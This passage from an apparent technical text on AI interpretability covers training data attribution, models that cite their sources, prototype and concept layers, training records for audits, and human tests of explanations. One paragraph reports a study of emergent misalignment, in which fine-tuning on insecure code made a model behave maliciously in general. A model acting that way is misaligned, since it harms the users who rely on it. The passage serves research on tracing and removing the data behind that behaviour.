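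They checked the method by full retraining, which was possible because their models were small and one of the two training sets, a selection of books, had only two million tokens. For four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and trained a new model on the rest. Removing the passages chosen by their own method made the generated text least likely on average. This is the most direct test available, though it covered only four texts.

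The ranking doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so a passage that made the text less likely can rank first. This may not matter to a developer who wants to know what a text is sensitive to, but such a passage would be as misleading to someone who asks where the text came from as (2, 2) is in the one-weight model.

### Why the right document can rank last

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on invented facts to find out where gradient methods go wrong. The training documents described made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value, and made-up rules for sorting objects. The model could have learned the answers only from those documents, so the researchers knew which ones a method should find. They measured how many of the true sources appeared at the top of each method's ranking.

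Repetition made the sources much harder to find. When one document stated each function, TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection, found about 90% of the sources. When 50 documents stated each function in different words, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that were phrased like the question but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero, even when only one document stated each function. Real training data likewise states well-known facts many times and surrounds them with similar statements about other things.

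Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the loss used to train language models. Its gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the words that state the fact add little to the document's average gradient. The hundreds of unremarkable tokens around them dominate it.

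They made two changes, dropping the factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, the simplest gradient method found 1% of the sources with neither change, about a third with either one alone, and all of them with both. On the sorting rules, dropping the factor moved one true source from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

A second test used an existing collection of real facts. The researchers removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model eight times to average out chance differences, and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, removing those chosen by TRAK lowered accuracy by 8% with the old loss and 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. The improvement therefore also holds for real facts, though every answer in the tests with invented facts was a single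 token. Anyone explaining a paragraph would also have to decide how many tokens to count, and would have no planted facts to check that choice against.

### From one output to a concept

A method that starts from one output tends to find documents with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a direction in activation space that represents a trait, such as flattery or malice. It replaces the slope of the output in the influence formula with the slope of the activation along that direction. It also uses sparse autoencoders to group training examples by meaning and scores whole groups.

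They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Each training set was half harmless examples and half bad ones. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, fine-tuned the model again, and had another language model score how "evil" its answers were. Removing those examples lowered the score substantially, and training on only the removed examples usually raised it. Their method did best on all four datasets, though ordinary influence functions also worked.

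A much faster method worked nearly as well as influence functions in many cases. It skips gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the direction, which took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for influence functions. But it may select text that resembles what the model would have written anyway, and training on such text changes the model little.

How well this approach explains an output depends on the reader's question. It suits a developer who asks why a model has become malicious, but not someone who asks why it gave one wrong date, because a direction for "wrong dates" is unlikely to single out the page responsible.

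### Matching words and meanings

Searching text takes much less computation than any of these calculations. OLMoTrace, a tool for the openly documented OLMo models, shows users training documents that contain exact stretches of the model's answer. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, counting rare words more heavily. Neither uses the model's weights, so both fail the crude test of replacing those weights with random numbers, because their results for a given answer would stay the same.

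Text matching can still be useful. BM25 did well throughout the tests with invented functions because the invented names appeared in both the question and the sources. If an answer contains a long, unusual sentence that appears in exactly one training document, the model most likely copied it. A match on a common phrase is much weaker evidence. Text matching also finds nothing when a model has learned from passages with different wording, as the larger model apparently did with the story about Hal.

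In *DataDignity*, Microsoft researchers Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a benchmark to separate documents that support an answer from documents that only resemble it. They had language models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and events that do not exist. They continued the training of nine open models on it and asked each model questions whose answers appear only in one article and paraphrases of it. Other variants of the article, called anti-documents, keep its topic, names and style but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions.

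The researchers also disguised the questions, for instance by placing them in a role-play or asking them indirectly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a correct source appeared among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best text search | Text search plus activations | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| In a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
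| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Key words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The best method was a ranker that the team trained on other FakeWiki articles with known sources, using anti-documents as wrong answers. Someone auditing an ordinary model would seldom have such labelled examples. The combined method needs no such training, but about 96% of its gain came from the text search, and the activations helped mainly when the key words had been replaced. Unfortunately, the eleven text searches in the comparison did not include BM25, which did well elsewhere.

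FakeWiki tests whether a method finds a document that supports an answer, but not whether the answer depended on that document, because the researchers did not remove the document and retrain. With paraphrases of the same article in the training data, the model might well have given the same answer without the original. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier likewise warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim".

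### How far the methods agree

If all these methods approximated the same thing, an auditor could choose the one that needs the least compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve of them on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

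Methods that used the same kind of information produced moderately similar rankings. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied with the task, but it was similar across models. Earlier studies had found that methods needing little compute could replace more compute-intensive ones on practical tasks such as tracing facts. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this works because the methods agree about which of two documents matters more, even where their full rankings differ.

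They conclude that each kind of method captures a different notion of influence and that a complete picture may need several. That may be too generous to some methods, because agreement would also be low if some of them were wrong. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it involved no retraining. Two auditors using different tools could give a court different lists of documents for the same output. The court would have good reason to ask what happened when each auditor removed the listed documents and retrained the model.

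### Using a ranked list

A list of documents lets a developer look for faults in the training data. If the top documents share a fault, the developer can remove them, repeat the last stage of training and see whether the output changes. The list can also help show whether the model recited an answer or put it together from related material. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) calls explanation the distinctive use of attribution. It also warns that documents that have strongly affected a model so far are not necessarily the best ones for training it further.

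The reader can also choose which outputs to contrast. In the influence formula, f can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. If f is the score for "refuse" minus the score for "accept", the formula estimates which records raised the score for refusal relative to acceptance. If f is only the probability of the words in the refusal letter, the list may consist of documents from which the model learned to write letters.

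The list leaves out the calculation. A model trained only on (1, 1.5) would also have learned w = 1.5 and multiplied it by 2, so models with different training histories can follow identical steps. A history can even suggest the wrong steps. If an attribution method linked Claude's answer to 36 + 59 with textbook pages about carrying the 1, a reader might conclude that the model carries the 1, but the attribution graph showed no such step.

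A short list can also mislead, because ten documents look like a complete account even when 50,000 others had more influence combined. Whoever supplies a list should therefore state what share of the estimated influence it covers and, where retraining is practical, how the output changes when the model is retrained without the listed documents. The comparison should include models retrained without an equal number of randomly chosen documents, with several runs of each, because two training runs on identical data can give different answers by chance.

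Retraining the lender's small credit network takes so little compute that an influence function is unnecessary. An auditor who suspects that old records from one district led to refusals can delete all of them, retrain the network and count the decisions that change. Deleting the records one at a time might show almost no effect, because the others would still be in the training data. The refused applicant could use the result of deleting them together to contest the decision, whereas a list of other borrowers' records would breach those borrowers' privacy.

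All of these methods also need the training data, which for most commercial models only the developer has. Methods that follow the training run need the order in which the model processed the data and details of its weights during training. A developer who did not save these can't recover them from the finished model.

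## Deciding what a model should keep from its training

A developer must decide what to save before anyone knows which outputs will need explaining. Anything not saved during training is usually lost, because repeating the run is expensive and may not produce the same model. The developer must also decide where to keep the information and who may look at it.

### Why the weights do not show which example taught what

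A weight is a running total of the adjustments made during training, so its final value doesn't show the individual adjustments, just as a bank balance doesn't show the individual deposits. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the dense design of ordinary networks, in which every prediction passes through a very large number of weights. The effect of one example spreads over all of them rather than following a path that someone could inspect.

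In the one-weight model that predicts y = w·x, saving two sums along with the weight would solve part of the problem. The weight, 1.5, is the sum of x·y over the examples (9) divided by the sum of x² (6). The weight alone isn't enough to work out what any example contributed, but someone who also saved the two sums can remove the example (1, 4) exactly, by subtracting its x·y of 4 from the 9 and its x² of 1 from the 6. The new weight is 5/5 = 1, the same as retraining without that example gives.

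But the two saved numbers don't identify the examples. The examples (1, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 2) would also give 9 and 6, so the developer has to keep the examples too. In a large network, the equivalent of the 6 is the curvature table used by influence functions, which is far too big to store.

A language model may reproduce a passage from its training data word for word. It usually can't identify where the passage came from, because ordinary training text has no source labels and training doesn't reward the model for learning them.

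### In the weights, in an index or in the developer's records

A historian may want to know why a model gave the wrong date for a battle. A developer could have prepared for her question in any of three places.

- **The weights.** The developer trains the model to name the document that contains a fact. The historian then needs only the model.
- **An index beside the model.** A searchable version of the training text shows her which passages resemble the answer. The model runs without the index, so the developer can keep it private or delete entries from it.
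- **The developer's records.** These include the order in which the model processed the data, copies of the weights saved during training (called checkpoints), and a log of changes to the data.

With checkpoints, the developer can ask earlier versions of the model the historian's question and find out when it began to give the wrong date. The data order then shows which documents the model had just processed. If a run on 1.2 trillion tokens has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, this narrows the search to 1.2 billion tokens, or about 8 million passages of 150 tokens. That is too many to read, but searching them for the name of the battle might leave only a few.

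The timing doesn't prove that one of those documents was responsible, because earlier ones may have prepared the model to learn the date. To test one of them, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before it, leave it out, and repeat the rest of the run in the same order. Deng and colleagues ran this kind of test for single training steps. The test requires a saved checkpoint and a record of the data order. If the document appears several times, the developer has to restart from a checkpoint before its first appearance.

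For a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes 16 GB, and 1,000 checkpoints take 16 TB. To resume training exactly, the developer also needs the optimizer's running averages. AdamW keeps two per weight, and storing them at four bytes each brings the total to 80 TB.

A log of changes to the data takes up almost no space, and for some faults it would be the most useful record. The researchers who investigated the Russian replies had to guess at the faulty translation, but a log entry about it would have immediately given them a possible cause to check.

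### Teaching a model to name its sources

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, were the first to try putting this information in the weights. They gave every training document a source identifier, a label that the model learns to associate with the document's content. Their method has two stages:

1. Continue training an existing model on documents that have their identifiers inserted in the text.
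2. Fine-tune it on questions paired with an answer and the identifier of the document that supports the answer.

The questions in the second stage came from only half of the documents. The researchers tested whether the model could cite the other half, which it had not been shown how to cite.

The experiment used 100,000 short documents, each with a few facts about two to four invented people. One document, about people called Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin, had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". The model was small, with 1.1 billion weights.

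Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked badly. When it came at the end, the model learned to write it after a whole document, but a question and its answer contain only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, it ranked the right document first 47.3% of the time. But the repetition added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English, since strings like "bro-goo-aus-joh" are not English.

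Another variant kept one identifier at the end of each document and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This did less damage to the model's English, but it makes every answer longer.

The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents, instead of shuffling the sentences, improved the model's answers but not its citations. Without the shuffled copies, training apparently did not require the model to connect the identifier with each separate fact.

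Because the identifiers contained parts of surnames, the model could have chosen one simply by matching it to the name in the question. Khalifa and colleagues compared the model's ten highest-ranked identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The lists hardly overlapped, so the model was mostly not relying on surname matches. With random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no part of a name, it still ranked the right document first 39.8% of the time.

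### Citing real documents

Real documents can be long and can state one fact in many ways, and an answer may draw on several of them. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested source identifiers on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, together with invented documents that the models could not have seen. The identifiers were document titles, and software prevented the models from citing titles outside the collection.

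Their baseline adds the document's title after each stretch of text. Their method, Active Indexing, also trains the model on questions and answers that another language model wrote about the documents. Some questions name a document and ask what it says about a person or thing. Others ask the model to combine facts from several documents and cite the source of each fact.

The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if a separate model judged that the document supported the claim. For papers and invented documents, the citation had to point to the document the question came from.

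| Source of the questions | Titles added, 7 billion weights | Active Indexing, 7 billion weights | Active Indexing, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | 30.8 |

Active Indexing is a large improvement, but most citations are still wrong. The strict rule for the last two rows slightly understates the results. In a check on a model trained only on the invented documents, 7% of answers cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one.

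Repeating the same text more often taught a model to name a document's title when shown the whole document (74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%), but the model got slightly worse at naming the source of its own answers (6.0%, down from 7.8%). With Active Indexing, those figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. Rewording the facts helped less without practice in citing them. Precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the length of the original documents, the largest amount tested.

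They also checked whether the model was just choosing a title that sounded right. They sorted the questions by how closely the correct title resembled the question and answer, compared with all the other titles. Precision was 55.9% where the title was a strong clue and still 40.0% where hundreds of other titles looked more likely. So the model had learned links between facts and documents, though it also used the title's resemblance when that helped.

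Active Indexing added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained. The longest training run took 320 hours of processor time, compared with 43 for the baseline. After training on the invented documents alone, all the models became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but the one trained with Active Indexing declined least, probably because its extra text was more varied.

When these models cite the wrong source, the citation can still look plausible. One model answered a question about Boston's efforts to give people internet access by citing "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which has a relevant title but does not support the claim. Another gave a sound explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document about the far right in Canada. A reader would probably notice the second mistake but would have to open the document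 to find the first.

### Predictions built from prototypes

PRISM, the design that Ley and colleagues published in July 2026, makes groups of training examples part of each prediction. It keeps the ordinary layers of a language model and changes the last step, where the final weights turn an activation into a score for every possible next token. PRISM first compares that activation with a bank of prototypes. A prototype is a learned list of numbers that stands for a group of similar positions in text. The model keeps the few closest prototypes and splits the activation z into their contributions and a remainder r:

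z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Each p is a prototype, and each a is its similarity to z, which can't be negative. The final weights W only multiply and add, so the token scores split in the same way:

Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

Suppose z is (0.8, 0.6) and the model keeps one prototype, (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.8. The prototype accounts for (0.8, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 0.6). If the final weights for the word "help" are (2, 1), the score for "help" is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The prototype contributes 1.6 and the remainder 0.6.

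A sparse autoencoder splits activations in a similar way, but researchers add it after training. PRISM learns its prototypes together with the rest of the model, and its training objective pulls each prototype towards activations that real text produces. In a small model trained on children's stories, this pull raised the typical similarity between a prototype and its nearest real activation from 0.18 to 0.99 and barely worsened the model's predictions. In one story about a birthday cake, the most important prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with the pull, but words like "tiger" and "gorilla" without it.

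Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to a model after it was trained. The best version reached a similarity of only 0.47, so a developer who wants this structure should include it from the start.

They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights and compared them with ordinary models of the same size on seven benchmarks. The largest PRISM model matched its counterpart when trained on one dataset, averaging 48.95% against 48.89%. On another dataset, it scored 47.3% against 49.7% and caught up only after training on five times as much text. The smaller PRISM models scored one to two points below their counterparts. At the largest size, the prototypes increased the number of weights by 1.7% and slowed training by less than 3%.

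The design also makes training data attribution faster. For each position in the training text, the developer stores which prototypes were active and a few related numbers, then calculates influence through the prototypes alone. This was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. The test covered only the 124-million-weight model trained on children's stories, and nobody removed the top-ranked text and retrained. Ley and colleagues say that their method does not show what retraining without the data would change. The method covers only the last step, so it can't explain why the earlier layers produced an activation close to one prototype rather than another.

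A prototype is probably too coarse to lead the historian to a page with the wrong date. One prototype in the largest model supports years such as 1945, 1941 and 1944 after phrases like "until America entered World War II in". From it she could correctly learn that the model was completing a year. But that model has 16,384 prototypes and uses up to 32 at a time, so an average prototype could have been active at about 20 million positions across 10 billion training tokens.

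Prototypes are better suited to broad kinds of output. Ley and colleagues identified 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them while the model wrote. Another language model rated the text for sexual content from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with almost no change in writing quality.

### A concept layer and an index of the training text

Guide Labs, a company whose researchers also worked on PRISM, built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that combines information in those weights with an index. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it.

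Before training, they listed about 33,700 concepts, mostly subjects such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine, along with some tones of writing. They trained a separate model, the annotator, to label passages with these concepts, and applied it to the training text. Steerling learned to predict the labels as well as the text. Its concept layer sits just before the final weights, so each token's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder, much as in PRISM.

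A concept's label may be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The sum would still be correct, but an auditor who read only the label would miss the information that mattered most.

Steerling is also trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, so hiding an input word is a reasonable way to measure its effect. Training constantly included inputs with hidden words, whereas setting income to zero in the toy credit network described a very odd applicant.

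On average, Steerling scored within about 10% of openly available models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer and how much from the shorter training. To separate the two effects, Madsen and colleagues trained series of smaller models with and without the layer. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as they increased computing power a thousandfold. The largest model they built has 8 billion weights, so this result may not hold for much larger ones.

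The index covers about 11 billion passages. For each passage it stores a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. At full precision the lists would take about 45 TB. Compression reduces the index to 808 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk.

To test the compressed index, the researchers searched for 1,000 passages that were already in it. The right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression loses little, but not that the search results help explain an output.

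Madsen and colleagues search for training text that resembles the output, but they write, "We do not claim training influence." They add that the similarity is meaningful if it reflects how the model represents the text. However, the lists in the index come from the annotator, a separate and much smaller model. Users of such an index need to know which model's representations it uses to measure similarity. A search by similarity could also return text like the anti-documents in FakeWiki, which share the answer's topic but lack the fact.

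### Reasons to keep more

A developer who has a record of where a fault came from can correct it at the source. Further training could teach the model the right date for the battle without this record, but the faulty page would stay in the data, and the next model trained on it might make the same mistake. The page may also have caused other wrong answers that nobody has noticed. The prototype method has the same weakness, because suppressing a prototype changes the output but not the training data.

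Sources also let people check a claim without understanding the model. The historian can open a cited document and see whether it gives the date, even though she can't interpret an activation. This works even when the model cites badly, as long as she opens the document. She may not, because a citation makes an answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

Finally, recovering the information after training takes a lot of computation and gives only approximate results. Influence functions may rank the wrong documents first, different attribution methods disagree, and prototypes added after training were much less like real text. A developer can delete unneeded records later but may have to train the model again to get records that weren't saved.

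### The cost in capability and storage

All four designs have drawbacks. Khalifa and colleagues' repeated identifiers made the model worse at ordinary English, Active Indexing multiplied the training text, one PRISM model needed five times as much data to catch up, and Steerling performs worse than models that had more training. A company competing on benchmark scores might reject any of these designs. The published tests only cover models with up to 14 billion weights, so nobody knows how serious the drawbacks would be in the largest commercial models.

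This objection does not apply to developer records, such as the data order or a checkpoint, or to an index, because none of these changes the model. For identifiers, Khalifa and colleagues suggest a compromise of labeling only sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia. That would suit readers who want to check facts, but it would not help a developer looking for the source of a fault, since faults often come from documents that nobody thought worth citing.

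Storage is a weaker objection. Storing an 808 GB index or even 80 TB of checkpoints is cheap compared with training a large model, and a developer can save fewer checkpoints. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 complete checkpoints would take about 10,000 TB, so the number saved would matter.

### Private and licensed text

A model that cites its sources may reveal things that the people in those sources would rather keep private. Even a title can do this if it includes the name of a patient or a court case. A licence may also allow a company to train on a text but not to show it to the public, as a publicly searchable index would.

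Huang and colleagues raise the privacy problem and suggest replacing the identifiers with codes. However, models learn meaningless labels poorly. In a preliminary test, a small Llama model trained on scientific papers ranked the correct title first 53.3% of the time, but the correct numerical code first only 2.0% of the time. A company that runs the model on its own computers could let it use titles internally and have other software replace them before users see them, though this would no longer protect privacy if the company published the weights.

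A better answer is to keep the sensitive records out of the model and let only auditors see them. The Court of Justice took this approach to trade secrets in CK's case, and the AI Office can already order companies to keep relevant data and documents. An auditor with the index and the training records could investigate the historian's wrong date and report the result without publishing anyone's text.

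The historian would have to trust the auditor, and there won't be enough auditors to investigate every odd answer. The auditor also needs to check that the records belong to the model, for example by restarting training from a checkpoint, processing the data in the recorded order, and seeing whether the weights come close to those in the next checkpoint.

Deletion is another reason to prefer an index or separate records. If someone is entitled to have their data erased, the developer can quickly remove their documents from an index, but reliably removing the knowledge from a model that has learned to cite them would require retraining it.

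### A source that supports the answer may not have caused it

A model can learn to answer questions and to cite sources as separate skills, just as Claude learned separately to add numbers and to explain addition. In another preliminary test by Huang and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion weights answered 34.7% of trivia questions correctly but cited the right Wikipedia article for 59.6% of them. It could often name the article without knowing the answer, probably because Wikipedia titles are easy to guess from the subject of a question.

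Huang and colleagues argue that training a model on a fact together with its source document's identifier links the two, so a citation is evidence of where the model learned the fact as well as support for it. That is plausible for the invented documents, since the model could not have learned their contents anywhere else. It is much less convincing for Wikipedia, because the models already knew a lot of it before the researchers attached any titles. The answer may therefore come from the earlier training and only the citation from the later training. The researchers did not try removing a cited document and retraining the model.

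The historian may need only support. If the cited document gives the right date and she trusts it, how the model learned the date hardly matters to her. Cause matters to the developer, who might otherwise delete a page that had no effect, and to a court deciding whether a company's model used a particular text.

Someone who needs a source that demonstrably affected an answer often does better with a model that searches for documents while it answers. The documents are then part of the input, so an auditor can delete one and run the model again without retraining. Searching can also be more accurate. On the invented documents, the model with Active Indexing was right 31.9% of the time from its weights alone, while a model with a good search tool was right 62.2% of the time. With a poor search tool the figure fell to 19.8%, and Huang and colleagues got the best results overall by combining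 Active Indexing with search. But a search tool can't explain things a model does without looking anything up, such as replying in Russian.

### Lists that are too long to use

Better records could also make explanations longer. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on an answer can be spread over tens of thousands of passages. A developer with perfect records might be able to name every one of them, but a list that long would not help the historian.

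Grouping helps if the groups match something a person did. A list of every untranslated response would have been useless to most people who asked about the Russian replies, but one sentence about the translation explains them all. This is another reason to keep the log of changes, which records training data in units such as "translated these prompts" or "added this collection". A developer can reverse such a change and test the result.

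Some outputs will not come from any such group. If a model's tone comes from millions of ordinary web pages, the developer can only say so and describe the collection.

### The EU's public summary of training content

As Huang and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training". According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. For example, a provider might list its main data collections and describe its other sources in general terms. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

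Huang and colleagues cite this duty as a reason to trace outputs to training data, but the summary can't do that. It describes the whole model, so it is the same for every output, including the answer in Russian and the same model's answer to the next user in English. It therefore fails the first check for an explanation in the same way as "equal weighting" did for CK. It also doesn't identify individual documents or show what the model learned from them.

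The historian might still learn from the summary that the developer used a collection of web pages that includes the one with the wrong date. She would then know that the model could have learned the date there, but not whether it did. The duty also doesn't cover a lender's small credit network, because it is not a general-purpose model.

### Choosing a record for a question

The data order, some checkpoints and a log of changes are the most sensible minimum. Keeping them doesn't make the model worse, the developer can keep them private, and nobody can recreate them afterwards. An index is worth adding where the developer may lawfully keep the training text. Source identifiers are harder to recommend for general use while most citations are wrong, though they may suit a small collection of trusted documents whose readers will check the citations.

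| Record | Question it can answer | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | What would the model do with a different input? | Which training examples taught it to do that |
| Source identifiers in the weights | Which document might support this claim? | Whether the model learned the claim from that document |
| Prototypes (PRISM) | Which kinds of text does the last step treat as similar to this one? | Which single document mattered, and what happened in earlier layers |
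| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | Which labelled concepts raised the score of this word? | Which documents taught the model to use them |
| Index of training text | Does the training data contain anything like this output? | Whether that text influenced the output |
| Data order and checkpoints | When did this behaviour begin, and does it still appear if training skips certain documents? | How the model computes the output |
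| Log of changes to the data | What did the developer alter before the behaviour began? | Whether the alteration caused it, until somebody reverses it and retrains |
| Public summary under the AI Act | Which main collections of data did the developer use? | Why the model produced any particular output |

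## Testing an explanation on people

Even when a developer keeps good records, an accurate explanation drawn from them may be useless to the person who asked. One item on the checklist for a single explanation was to ask someone with the reader's background what would have changed the output. One person could answer correctly by luck, but an experiment with more people can measure simulatability, which is how well a person given an explanation can predict what the model does on other inputs.

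### Four groups of readers

Suppose the lender with the small credit network wants to know whether the loan officer's sentence helps refused applicants. It recruits people who might apply for credit and asks them all to predict the network's decisions on new applications. Everyone sees the refused applicant's figures and the refusal. The lender randomly assigns people to four groups that get different help. The scores below are invented.

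| Group | Help | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No help | None | 60% |
| Simpler aid | Five other applications and their outcomes | 72% |
| Explanation | "Refused because debts exceed income; with debts of 2.75 or less it would have been granted" | 80% |
| Wrong explanation | "Your income is below the required minimum" | 52% |

Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. Here that is

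utility = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points

But showing people a handful of past decisions would have gained 12 of those 20 points, so the sentence adds only 8 points over that simpler aid. If it had added none, the lender could have sent out the examples instead and skipped the work of writing and checking explanations.

The false letter helps to show whether people use an explanation's content, since any extra text may make them look harder at the figures. If the false letter had also raised the score to 80%, the lender would have no evidence that the content of the true sentence helped. In the table, the false letter lowers the score to 52%, so people apparently believed it. The lender should also ask both groups how convincing they found their text. If the ratings are similar, the lender can't count on its customers to notice a false explanation.

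Each person should be in only one group. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier experiment in which the same people always judged the same cases first without explanations and then with them. Those people may have improved simply through practice.

### Choosing the test questions

The choice of questions can determine which explanation does best. Here are four questions the lender might ask, with the answer each text suggests. The first three each change one figure in the refused applicant's file, and the fourth describes someone else who has lived at their address for one year.

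| Question | Network's decision | True sentence suggests | False letter suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts of 2.5 | Credit | Credit | Refusal |
| Debts of 2.9 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Income of 2.2 | Credit | Refusal | Perhaps credit |
| Income of 4, debts of 4.5 | Credit | Refusal | Credit |

On these four questions, readers of the false letter could outscore readers of the true sentence by three to two. A higher income does help, so someone who believes the invented minimum will often guess correctly. The true sentence gives its readers an advantage only on the first question. The invented scores above are based on the assumption that most questions were like that one.

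The lender should therefore choose questions that resemble the decisions the reader will face, and include some on which the true and false explanations disagree. If an applicant plans to pay off debt, the questions should be about debts. Failures on income questions are still worth reporting, because they show the lender what to add to its letter.

### Beating a simpler picture

An explanation can lose most of its apparent advantage when it is compared with a simpler aid, as happened in a well-known experiment on feature visualizations. These are artificial images that show what a unit in an image classifier responds to. A program makes one by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to activate the unit more strongly. Supporters claimed that these images isolate what causes the unit to respond. Photographs seem worse at this, because a unit that responds to dogs' eyes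 will also be active on photographs of whole dogs' faces.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim on paid online participants. Each question showed two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, with a plain square covering a different part of each copy. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. Most groups could consult nine reference images for the unit. Each group had 50 participants, who each answered 18 main questions. Two of the researchers also took the test to estimate the best that people could do.

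| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit strongly | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of the two | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

Feature visualizations scored 68% according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its table. Using the abstract's figure, their utility is 68 − 60 = 8 points compared with no images, but only 1 to 2 points compared with the simpler images, which scored 66% to 67%. Using the table's figure, the gains are 7 points and 0 to 1 point. The margin of error was about 4 points for feature visualizations and 3 for most of the other groups, so the margin for the difference is about 5 points (the square root of 4² + 3²). The gain over no images exceeds this margin, but the gain over photographs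 could easily be chance.

Common sense also explains much of the score. Someone who always picked the copy with the main object uncovered would be right 63% of the time without seeing any reference images.

The squares had a fixed size and may have covered the decisive part of a photograph only roughly, so a finer test might still find some advantage for feature visualizations. The result is also older and covers only single units in one image network, so it gives no direct evidence about language models or the features that sparse autoencoders find. Tests of newer methods still need a similar comparison, because without the group that saw photographs, this experiment would have looked like a success for feature visualizations.

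### When heatmaps help

Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the output of an entire classifier rather than that of one unit. They recruited 1,150 online participants and, after excluding those who had not cooperated, analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images along with the classifier's decisions and, in most groups, heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. They then predicted its decisions on seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this process twice with other images.

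Participants can't see the heatmaps during the test. If they could, a map that merely encoded the classifier's answer would get a perfect score without teaching them anything about the classifier.

The researchers also had to keep participants from predicting the classifier's answers just by recognizing what was in the image. In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. It was wrong on half the images in both tasks, so someone who correctly named every animal would predict its answers only half the time. The second task used two families of leaves that few participants would have known.

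One group received a control map, which marks the parts of an image that tend to catch the eye, without using the classifier. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests for some of the groups.

| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
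| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM had a utility of 20.9 points. Its maps highlighted the background, and people learned to ignore the animal. SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image in turn also helped significantly. On the leaves, the best methods gained nearly 10 points, and they included Saliency, which was one of the weakest for huskies. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

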